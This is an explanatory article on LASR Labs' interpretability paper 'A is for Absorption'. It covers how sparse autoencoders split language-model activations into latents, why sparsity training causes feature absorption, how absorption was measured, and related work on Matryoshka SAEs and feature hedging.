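# LASR Labs' interpretability research: feature absorption in sparse autoencoders and related papers

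## The LASR Labs programme and the basics of sparse autoencoders

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) is a 13-week programme in London in which small supervised teams each write a research paper on AI safety. Its best-known paper on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, concerns sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that split a language model's internal activity into parts a person can read. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a part can seem to have a clear meaning yet fail to activate in some cases where it should. For example, a part that seems to mark every word beginning with S may stay off for "short" because a more specific part already carries that information. They named this effect feature absorption.

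### The programme

LASR Labs began as AI Safety Hub Labs, a name it still mentioned in some later calls for participants. It belongs to Arcadia Impact, a charity that, according to Escape the City's *Arcadia Impact*, also runs a taskforce on AI governance. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, industry and universities that the UK government launched in November 2024, is a separate British body with the same acronym.

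Participants work in teams of three or four under an outside supervisor, often a researcher from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute or a university. They spend "week 0" reading and criticising a handful of possible projects, then state their preferences, and the organisers match them into teams. Each team spends the other 12 weeks on its project and submits a paper at the end.

The absorption paper tested public models with public tools on a task whose correct answers are easy to obtain, which is roughly what twelve weeks allows. The team worked mainly with a small open model and autoencoders trained by others, and chose a spelling task because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. They ran out of time for several questions that later appeared in a follow-up post and a longer version of the paper.

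The programme's publication record has improved quickly. In 2023, AI Safety Hub ran it as an unpaid programme with five projects. LASR Labs reports that four of the five groups got papers into workshops at NeurIPS or into ICLR, two of the main machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from 2024. The 2025 results are stronger evidence of quality, because workshop review is usually lighter than the main conference's. That year, the NeurIPS main conference accepted three LASR papers and selected the absorption paper for an oral, a talk that only a small share of accepted papers get. The 2024 cohort wrote that paper, so some of the credit for 2025 belongs to them. LASR Labs also reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. Most of these counts come from the programme's own recruiting posts, though the conference schedule confirms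 the oral.

### The versions of the absorption paper

David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka and Hardik Bhatnagar share first authorship of the feature absorption paper. Joseph Bloom, of Decode Research, supervised them. Satvik Golechha joined later; ML Anthology's *Chanin, David* page lists five authors for the 2024 workshop paper and six for the NeurIPS 2025 paper.

Chanin and colleagues posted the first version of *A is for Absorption* on the preprint server arXiv on 22 September 2024 and the fourth eight days later. Two workshop versions went to NeurIPS 2024. The one at the Interpretable AI workshop has the subtitle the paper kept, *Studying Feature Splitting and Absorption in Sparse Autoencoders*. The other has a subtitle ending "in Spelling Tasks" and a different abstract, which warns only that absorption "may present an obstacle" to using sparse autoencoders in practice. The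 paper's oral presentation was on 4 December 2025, in NeurIPS's *Oral 4A Language Model 2* session.

The main change between the first and last versions of the paper is its claim about what causes absorption. In 2024 the team had tested more than 200 autoencoders, all of one design, on one model and one task. Chanin and colleagues suspected that the cause was "promoting sparsity in the presence of co-occurring features", but they had not shown this. A reader of the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *A is for Absorption*, asked how a "starts with S" part could skip particular words. Bloom's reply began "Short answer, I don't know". He then offered some hypotheses and said he regretted that the project had not got that far.

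A follow-up post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, reports the missing test, using artificial data in which the experimenters control which features occur together. The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper includes similar toy experiments and adds a proof that absorption lowers the autoencoder's training loss when one feature implies another. It also extends the measurements to autoencoders that the team trained on two more models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It keeps the spelling task and the finding that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity does not eliminate absorption. Anyone citing the paper for the cause of absorption therefore needs the later version.

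### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of numbers. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model used for most of the absorption results, each activation has about 2,300 numbers.

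Those numbers seldom mean much individually. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the model represents the concept by adding some amount of that direction to the vector. Such a concept is called a feature. For example, suppose the feature "starts with S" has direction **s** and the feature "is the word *short*" has direction **w**. The activation for "sand" is then **s** and the activation for "short" is **s** + **w**, if we ignore everything else the model represents about these words. The second feature never occurs without the first, because "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call such a pair a hierarchy, with "starts with S" as the parent and "short" as the child.

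If every feature had a direction perpendicular to all the others, Gemma-2-2B could represent only about 2,300 features, far too few for what it has learned. Superposition gets around this limit by letting the directions overlap slightly, so many more fit. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three at 120 degrees to one another, which could stand for "starts with S", "starts with T" and "starts with D". The activation for a token that starts with S scores 1 along the S direction and −0.5 along each of the other two, so setting negative scores to zero recovers the right letter. This works because no word starts with two letters. If many features were active together, the overlaps would add up to noise, so superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at any time. At the same NeurIPS session as the absorption paper,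 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore reported that open language models are in a regime of strong superposition.

Superposition also makes a model hard to interpret. Each number in an activation mixes contributions from many unrelated features, and researchers don't know in advance which directions represent those features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding those directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation *a* into a list of values *z*, and its decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *â* of the activation:

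$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The *W*s are matrices of learned weights, the *b*s are learned offsets, and σ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of *z* is a latent, which "fires" when its value is above zero. There are many more latents than numbers in the activation. Chanin and colleagues mostly used SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, the public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

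Each latent has one row in the encoder matrix, which determines when it fires, and one column in the decoder matrix, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Suppose **s** and **w** are perpendicular unit vectors, the offsets are zero, and an SAE has learned **s** as both the row and column of latent 1 and **w** as both the row and column of latent 2. On "short", the encoder computes **s**·(**s** + **w**) = 1 for latent 1 and **w**·(**s** + **w**) = 1 for latent 2. The decoder then adds the two columns and recovers **s** + **w** exactly. On "sand" only latent 1 fires, and on "dog" neither does.

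Nothing in the design forces an SAE to find this solution. Training pushes it towards whatever makes the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total latent activity multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. Without this penalty, an SAE with 16,000 latents could reconstruct activations well using thousands of latents at once, and no one could interpret the result. In the example, "short" has no reconstruction error and a penalty of 2λ, while "sand" has a penalty of λ. Switching latent 1 off for "short" would reduce the penalty by λ, but the reconstruction would then lack **s**, which would add 1 to the error. Both latents should therefore fire whenever λ is below 1. This calculation assumes that the column for "short"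 contains only **w**, but training can mix some of **s** into it, which causes absorption.

The usual measure of an SAE's sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire per token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The example SAE fires 2, 1, 1 and 0 latents on the four tokens "short", "sand", "sing" and "dog", so its L0 over them is 1. Real values are higher. Two of the Gemma Scope SAEs that the absorption paper examines closely have L0s of 59 and 105.

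Some SAEs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each token. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that also zeroes positive values below a learned threshold.

### Latents, features and probes

Earlier papers used "feature" both for a concept in the model and for a unit in the SAE. Chanin and colleagues use "feature" for an idealised human-understandable concept that the model represents, and "latent" for a unit in the SAE, which may or may not match a feature. Absorption is a mismatch between the two, so it would be hard to describe using one word for both.

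Researchers normally work out what a latent stands for by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, which websites such as Neuronpedia show on dashboards. If the top examples all start with S, they label the latent "starts with S". This method misses cases where the latent should have fired but did not, because the examples include only places where it fired.

Precision and recall separate those two kinds of error. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases on which it fires. If 100 tokens start with S, and a latent fires on 76 of them and on 4 other tokens, its precision is 76 out of 80, or 95%, and its recall is 76 out of 100, or 76%. The F1 score, here about 0.84, combines the two and is high only when both are high. A dashboard gives a fair idea of a latent's precision but almost no information about its recall.

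Measuring recall requires labels, which is why the work uses a spelling task, where the first letter of every token in the vocabulary is known. It also requires evidence that the activation contains the information, because an SAE cannot extract what the model does not represent. Researchers get this evidence by training a probe for each letter, a simple classifier (usually logistic regression) fitted to activations with labelled examples. If the S probe identifies "short" as starting with S from its activation but the "starts with S" latent does not activate, the failure is in the SAE rather than the model. Bloom made the same point on LessWrong, writing that the absorption work is about "how SAEs obscure how models work".

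The probe also yields a direction that estimates **s**. Researchers can compare this direction with the latents using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting is a kind of mismatch that was known before absorption. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described it in 2023. A concept that has a single latent in a small SAE often has several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, a latent for mathematics becomes one for algebra and one for geometry. In the running example, "starts with S" might split into one latent for capital S and another for small s.

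Chanin and colleagues found a real case of feature splitting with the letter L. In a Gemma Scope SAE at the model's first layer, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l and another on tokens that start with a capital L. They detected such splits with k-sparse probes, which are restricted to the *k* most useful latents. Going from one latent to two raised the F1 score markedly for L, because each latent covers cases the other misses, but hardly changed it for N. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose by inspection after seeing that clear splits raised it by 0.05 to 0.1. By this measure, sparser SAEs split features more.

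"A is for Absorption" does not treat splitting as a defect. Both L latents are easy to identify, together they cover the letter, and for some purposes two narrow latents are more useful than one broad one. Absorption is a bigger problem because the broad latent remains and looks intact but has exceptions that its examples don't reveal.

### Ablation

A probe shows that an activation contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers ablate a latent: they set it to zero, run the rest of the model on the altered activation, and check how the output changes. Because an SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, Chanin and colleagues first add the reconstruction error back in, so that any change in the output comes from the missing latent and not from the SAE's inaccuracy.

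To test spelling, the researchers show the model a few worked examples and then ask for the first letter of a new word. The score is the model's logit for the correct letter (its raw output before conversion to a probability) minus the average logit of the 25 wrong letters. If S gets 12 on "short" and the other letters average 4, the score is 8. If zeroing a latent lowers the score to 3, the model was relying heavily on that latent to spell the word.

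In the tidy SAE from the example, zeroing the "starts with S" latent on "short" should greatly reduce the spelling score, while zeroing the "short" latent should barely change it, since the latter's column contains none of **s**.

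## Why training for sparsity causes feature absorption

### Absorption and harmless splitting

Training can improve on the tidy SAE by adding **s** to the decoder column of the "short" latent. That latent then supplies the whole activation for "short", **s** + **w**, so the "starts with S" latent can stay off. The reconstruction is as good as before, but one latent fires instead of two. This is called feature absorption. The decoder column of a child's latent includes the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stays off whenever the child is present.

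| Latent | Fires on | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | words starting with S, except "short" | **s** |
| "Short" | "short" | **s** + **w** |

The decoder column of the "starts with S" latent is still exactly **s**, so checking only that column would not reveal the exception, which is in the encoder.

The harmless split between capital L and lowercase l leaves no such exception. The LessWrong post *looking for feature absorption automatically* adds that people can predict a split, whereas absorption leaves "surprising holes". "Short" and "starts with S" are unrelated in meaning, and the SAE mixes them only because they occur together.

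### The proof

To show that absorption lowers the training loss, Chanin and colleagues compare a range of SAEs that differ in one number, δ, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). They assume that features are perpendicular vectors of length 1, that a feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and that the SAE has no offsets. The paper calls the parent f₁ and the child f₂, which are **s** and **w** in the running example. The two latents have these weights:

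$$\text{encoder rows: } \mathbf{s} - \delta\mathbf{w} \ \text{ and } \ \mathbf{w}$$

$$\text{decoder columns: } \mathbf{s} \ \text{ and } \ \mathbf{w} + \delta\mathbf{s}$$

Only three kinds of token are possible, because the child never occurs without the parent:

| Token | Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction | Total latent activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | **s** | 1 | 0 | **s** | 1 |
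| "short" | **s** + **w** | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)**s** + **w** + δ**s** = **s** + **w** | 2 − δ |
| "dog" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reader on LessWrong was puzzled that a "starts with S" latent can skip a particular word. This can happen because of the first encoder row, which is **s** − **w** at δ = 1. The row gives 1 on "sand", but on "short" the **w** part cancels the **s** part, so it gives 0. The row can include a similar subtraction for every other S word that has its own latent.

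The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so only the sparsity penalty can favour one of these SAEs over another. Let p₁₁ be the share of tokens that have both features and p₁₀ the share that have only the parent. The average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is then

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This penalty falls steadily as δ rises, provided the child occurs. Suppose the parent is present on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%, so p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. The penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. Reducing λ shrinks the benefit but doesn't reverse it, because absorption doesn't increase reconstruction error.

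### Does the saving come from a longer decoder column?

The proof lets the second decoder column grow from length 1 to length √2. This might seem unfair, because any SAE can reduce its L1 penalty by halving all its latents and doubling all its columns, without changing what it represents. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing every column at length 1, or by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its column. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that these two methods have the same best solutions up to scaling, so the proof only needs to be checked under one of them.

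Chanin and colleagues do not report this check. If each latent is weighted by the length of its column, the sparsity penalty with full absorption is 0.20 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.271. This is still below the 0.30 without absorption, but the reduction shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.029. The penalty for "short" is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls continuously from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

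The tidy SAE reaches **s** + **w** by taking one step along **s** and another along **w**, a total distance of 2. An SAE with full absorption goes there in a straight line, a distance of √2, and no combination of length-1 columns gives a shorter path. For these three kinds of token, full absorption therefore has the lowest sparsity penalty of any exact solution, not only of those in the family that the proof covers.

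### What the proof leaves open

The proof compares solutions within one family and does not show that training must end at δ = 1. Its conclusion holds "assuming the SAE learns or is constrained to these forms" of weights. It also assumes that features are perpendicular, but superposition makes them overlap in a real model.

Dorrell removes the second assumption. He shows that a parent and its child cannot both have their own latents in an optimal solution if the angle θ between their directions is nonzero. To see why, suppose we reduce the parent's latent by a tiny fraction ε of the child's latent and add ε times the parent's column to the child's column. The reconstruction stays the same, and the parent's latent never becomes negative because the child fires only when the parent does. For each unit of child activity, the penalty falls by ε and the longer column adds back only ε cos θ. The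 change therefore reduces the loss unless θ is zero, so giving the parent and child their own latents is not even a local optimum.

This result is also limited because Dorrell studies an idealised version of the problem, in which the latent values for each token are chosen directly instead of being computed by an encoder. His conditions rule out some solutions but don't identify the one that training will find. The conditions do seem to hold in practice. He tested roughly 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on the small language model GPT-2, and none violated them.

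In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study partial minima, where training can get stuck because changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss. They prove that hierarchies of concepts make absorption patterns possible, and they connect these patterns to partial minima. In their example, one latent fires on Border Collies and another on three other dog breeds.

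Tang and colleagues treat absorption as a solution that training can get stuck in even though its loss is higher than the best solution's, while Chanin and colleagues and Dorrell find that absorption reduces the loss. A better training algorithm could avoid absorption if the first account is right, but would only produce it more reliably if the second is. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, the second account is more convincing. Tang and colleagues analyse a loss with no sparsity penalty and simplify it by considering each feature on its own. Their analysis therefore leaves out the reduction in loss on tokens where parent and child features occur together, which the other two results depend on.

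### Absorption in toy models

Experiments on artificial data show that ordinary training does lead to absorption. Chanin and colleagues made activations from four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present 25% of the time and the other three were each present 5% of the time. Every feature had strength 1 whenever it was present. They then trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations.

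When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, with each latent's encoder row and decoder column matching one feature. The researchers then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. These are the rates in the worked example above. The SAE now learned the full absorption solution. The latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder column for feature 1 became a mixture of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3, which remained independent. Only the dependence between features 0 and 1 had changed, so it must have caused the absorption.

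The team's follow-up post repeated the test with ten features represented in nine dimensions, so that their directions overlapped, and absorption still appeared. The setup is less realistic in giving the SAE exactly as many latents as there are features, because nobody knows how many features a real model has. *Broken Latents*, a later post, found that a fix for absorption that had worked with equal numbers failed when the SAE had fewer latents than features.

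### Partial absorption

Real features probably vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent vary slightly around 1, its latent usually kept firing alongside the child's, but only weakly. They call this partial absorption. The SAE produced these values:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
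| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A latent that has absorbed another feature always adds the two directions in the same proportion, so it can't follow changes in the parent's strength, and the parent's latent makes up the difference. The numbers fit a child's column of length 1 that holds about 0.78 of **s** for every 1 of **w**. When both features are at full strength, the child's latent has an activation of 1.27 and supplies all of **w** and 0.78 of **s**, and the parent's latent adds the remaining 0.22 of **s**. The parent's latent adds 0.12 when the parent's strength is 0.90, and nothing when it is 0.75. Latents can add **s** but can't subtract it, which probably explains why the child's column absorbs an amount near the bottom of the parent's usual range. The total activity when both features are at full strength is 1.49, compared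 with 2 in the tidy solution.

Partial absorption also appeared in a run with an imperfect hierarchy, where the parent (feature 0) was absent in 5% of the child's (feature 1's) occurrences. The parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. In this setting, absorption causes reconstruction error whenever the child occurs alone, because the child's column adds some of the parent's direction. The amount of absorption also depends on the sparsity penalty. In the follow-up post's version of this run, quadrupling the L1 coefficient switched the parent's latent off completely when both features were present.

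Partial absorption can mislead people, depending on the activation threshold they use to decide that the parent feature is present. Someone who counts any activation of the latent would still detect the parent at 0.22. Someone who uses a threshold of 0.5 would miss it at 0.22 but detect it at 0.67.

### Absorption without an L1 penalty

The proof depends on the L1 penalty, but other ways of enforcing sparsity can also cause absorption. Chanin and colleagues found a clear absorption pattern in a batch top-k SAE, a variant of TopK in which *k* is an average over a batch of tokens rather than a fixed number for each token. They used 12 perpendicular features. The parent was present 40% of the time, and the child was present in 60% of those cases. The other ten features each occurred independently 15% of the time.

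The paper's text gives *k* as 2, though a figure caption gives 12. 2 is much more plausible, since 12 would allow a latent for every feature on every token. It also explains the result, because an average token has 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 features, slightly more than the SAE can represent with one latent each. Absorption saves one latent on the 24% of tokens that have both parent and child, which brings the average down to 1.90, within the limit. The SAE can then use the spare capacity to reconstruct other features. With *k* = 3, the SAE would gain little from absorption in this toy model. A real model probably has far more active features than any practical *k* allows.

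### Is absorption a defect or an efficient code?

If absorption represents the same information with less activity, it is not obviously a fault. On LessWrong, the commenter jiaxing wu asked the team why they considered it "pathological" and offered two other explanations. An SAE with too few latents might reasonably give some child features their own latents and use the parent's latent for the rest. Or people might be mislabelling the latents, so that one they call "starts with E" may really mean "starts with E and is not *elephant*".

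The toy SAE had a latent for every feature and still absorbed one, so a shortage of latents cannot be the whole explanation. The labelling argument is stronger. Dorrell describes absorption as ordinary feature splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". On this view, the latents are consistent, and the mistake is reading the leftover category as the whole concept.

Absorption can also be efficient by description length, a stricter measure than L0. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes judging SAEs by this measure, which is roughly the number of bits needed to record which latents fire. In its toy model with two yes-or-no features, replacing them with three mutually exclusive ones always lowers L0, but shortens the description only if the two features occur together often enough. Applying the same formula to absorption shows that it shortens the description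 whenever the parent is present on less than half of tokens. For example, with a parent on 25% of tokens and a child on 5%, the description takes about 1.10 bits without absorption and 1.01 with it.

The objection is right about efficiency, but the team argues that absorption makes SAEs harder to use for interpretation. Chanin and colleagues call a latent interpretable only if it behaves "in line with how it appears to behave" when someone inspects its activations. A "starts with S" latent that skips "short" fails this test because it misleads the person reading it. In the LessWrong thread, the team added that absorption enlarges the diagrams researchers make when they trace how a model spells. They would like to include one "starts with E" latent, but they also need the latent for "Europe" and those for all the other E words that have absorbed the letter.

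A more accurate label would solve the problem only if someone could write it. Researchers can do this for spelling because they can find every exception by checking a word list. Chanin and colleagues are more concerned about uses such as detecting bias or deception. Nobody has a complete list of deceptive cases, so if a latent appears to track deception, nobody can say which kinds it misses.

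## How absorption was measured in language models and what reduces it

### The first-letter task

To test whether absorption happens in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues treated each of the 26 possible first letters of a word as a parent feature. They used only vocabulary tokens made up of English letters, with or without a leading space. The number of possible children is very large, since any word with its own latent could absorb its letter.

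The worked examples in the prompts have the form "tartan has the first letter: T". Gemma-2-2B names the first letter accurately for tokens of any length, although it gets worse at spelling whole words as they get longer. The researchers took the activation at the word's own token. They trained the probes on 80% of the words and ran every test on the other 20%. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction. There was usually one obvious candidate, and choosing latents by sparse probing instead gave nearly identical results.

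The comparison covered every Gemma Scope residual stream SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and none matched the probe. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. These ranges are a poor guide to choosing an SAE because the best L0 differed by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest values.

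Absorption would lower recall in sparse SAEs, but so could more ordinary problems, such as a firing threshold that is too high. The team therefore examined one failure closely.

### The "short" case

The example comes from an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it.

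Latent 1085 fires there instead. It responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT". Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but the latent fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much of the S direction to "short" as latent 6510 adds to other S words. In the two-feature example, a column with full absorption has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent. The 0.12 here is probably so much lower because the column also has to represent everything else the model encodes about the word. Someone looking only at cosine similarities could easily dismiss 0.12 as noise.

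In an ablation experiment, zeroing latent 1085 lowered the spelling score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. This alone does not prove absorption, because latent 1085 appears to be about the word "short", and removing it might hurt spelling by hiding which word it is. The researchers therefore removed the probe's direction from the latent and zeroed what was left. The large effect disappeared, so the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the latent's small S component.

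In a separate experiment, the team tried to change the letter the model gave by zeroing the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another letter. In the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but it changed the answer completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would produce that pattern, since zeroing the main latent does nothing on a word where it was already off.

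### The absorption rate

To count such cases across hundreds of SAEs, Chanin and colleagues automated the procedure:

1. Find the letter's main latents, including any splits, with sparse probes and the F1 threshold of 0.03. This keeps harmless splits out of the count.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random 200 and estimate from those.
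3. Estimate every latent's ablation effect on each of these tokens, using a faster approximation called integrated gradients.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0.

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of tokens the probe correctly identifies}}$$

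The team chose these thresholds by inspection, and the "short" case passes them easily. The team expects similar results from any F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05, any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any lead between 0.5 and 3.

Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. This makes sense because a wider SAE has more latents available for individual words, and a sparser one gains more from switching a latent off. The rate varied a lot by letter but had no obvious pattern by layer. The team also found absorption in SAEs trained on the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including some TopK SAEs on Llama. These smaller tests show that the effect is not limited to Gemma or to JumpReLU, but they were too few to rank SAE designs.

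The count is a deliberate underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers (numbered from 0), because around layer 18 the model copies the first letter from the word's token to the end of the prompt. After that, changing the word's activation has little effect on the answer.

A bigger limitation is that all of these rates come from one task, and there is less evidence about other concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. This looks like absorption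 with a parent feature that is about meaning, but it is a single example.

Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, tests many more concepts, using families such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, but uses "absorption" to mean that the parent replaces its children. Suppose *k* children are active and each differs from the parent by an amount α. Using only the parent's latent adds a sparsity penalty of λ and an error of *k*α² to the loss, while using only the children's latents adds a penalty of *k*λ. The parent's latent gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²*k*/(*k* − 1). In SAEs on the small model Pythia-160M, the relation between parent and child columns followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 on families held back for the final test. In the "short" case, the child takes over from the parent, so these results don't measure how common that problem is.

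### The revised metric in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the measure into one of eight tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin helped to implement it. To make it work at every layer, they replaced ablation with a calculation of how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction, which is its activation times the overlap between its decoder column and the probe. Let *M* be the total from the main latents and *A* the total from the other latents that add a positive amount. If *M* falls short of the amount in the model's own activation, the token's score is

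$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. In the toy example of partial absorption, the parent's latent supplied 0.22 of **s** and the child's supplied 0.78, so the score would be 0.78. The original metric would not have counted this as absorption, because the parent's latent was still firing.

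Unlike the original rate, the SAEBench score doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed direction. It may also overstate absorption, because the published settings switch off the formula's minimum cosine similarity, minimum contribution and cap on the number of absorbing latents. Any latent that happens to point slightly towards the S direction therefore adds to *A*, and superposition makes such overlaps common. The original rate is best read as a lower bound on absorption, and the SAEBench score as a way to compare SAEs.

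Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and focused on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The standard design with an L1 penalty had the most absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs, described below, had the least. Karvonen and colleagues report a 30 to 40% advantage for hierarchical designs on this and one other test. Larger SAEs had more absorption in every design, though only slightly more for Matryoshka, and a higher L0 reduced it.

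Good reconstruction did not predict low absorption. At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven for reconstruction. Gated SAEs determine separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, while p-annealing SAEs change the form of the sparsity penalty during training. Gated SAEs reconstructed better than p-annealing SAEs but consistently absorbed more. This is expected if absorption is an efficient code. Researchers who choose an SAE by its reconstruction at a given L0 may therefore be selecting for absorption.

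### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is several SAEs of increasing size that share latents. Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents in a fixed order. Training works as follows:

1. Encode the activation once, as in a batch top-k SAE.
2. Reconstruct the activation using only the first 2,048 latents and record the error.
3. Add the next group of latents and record the error again, repeating this at 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536 latents.
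4. Train on the sum of the five errors.

Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in a later one. If the S latent fires on "short", the first group reconstructs **s** but misses **w**, for a squared error of 1. If the S latent stays off, the first group reconstructs neither, and the error is 2. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent in the full SAE, but it now adds 1 to the error of every smaller SAE that contains the parent without the child. If both latents are in the same group, no smaller SAE contains one without the other, so absorption adds no error and this protection is lost.

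On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, against 0.49 for an ordinary batch top-k SAE. It also needed only one latent per letter on average, against three. Its drawbacks were small by comparison, as it explained 70% of the variance in activations instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. The advantage is clearest at the usual sparsity levels. Karvonen and colleagues found that above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs across their tests. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that even with nesting, nothing guarantees the same useful features will reappear in another training run.

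### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows a less visible drawback, roughly the opposite of absorption: an SAE with too few latents mixes features it has no room for into the latents it does have. Chanin and Dulka, who also co-wrote the absorption paper, did this work with Adrià Garriga-Alonso in a project for MATS, another research training programme.

If an SAE has a single latent whose direction is exactly **s**, it misses **w** whenever the child is present. With the parent on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%, as before, the average squared error is 0.05. If the direction instead includes 0.24 of **w** for every 1 of **s**, reconstruction gets slightly worse on "sand" and much better on "short", and the average error falls to about 0.038. In the paper's experiment with these rates, the trained latent did contain about a quarter as much of the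 child as of the parent. Raising the sparsity penalty does not help, because the latent fires on the same tokens either way.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error when latents are too few |
| Relation needed between features | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Gets worse when the SAE is | Wider | Narrower |
| Child's direction in the parent's encoder row | Subtracted | Added |
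| Parent's decoder column | Unchanged | Also gains some of the child |

To measure hedging in real SAEs (last row), the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old decoder columns moved along the directions of the new ones more than expected by chance. They tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it did not reach zero at any width.

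This matters for Matryoshka SAEs because their inner levels are narrow SAEs. The first level in Bussmann and colleagues' version has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is a problem. The nesting therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging, which an absorption score does not measure.

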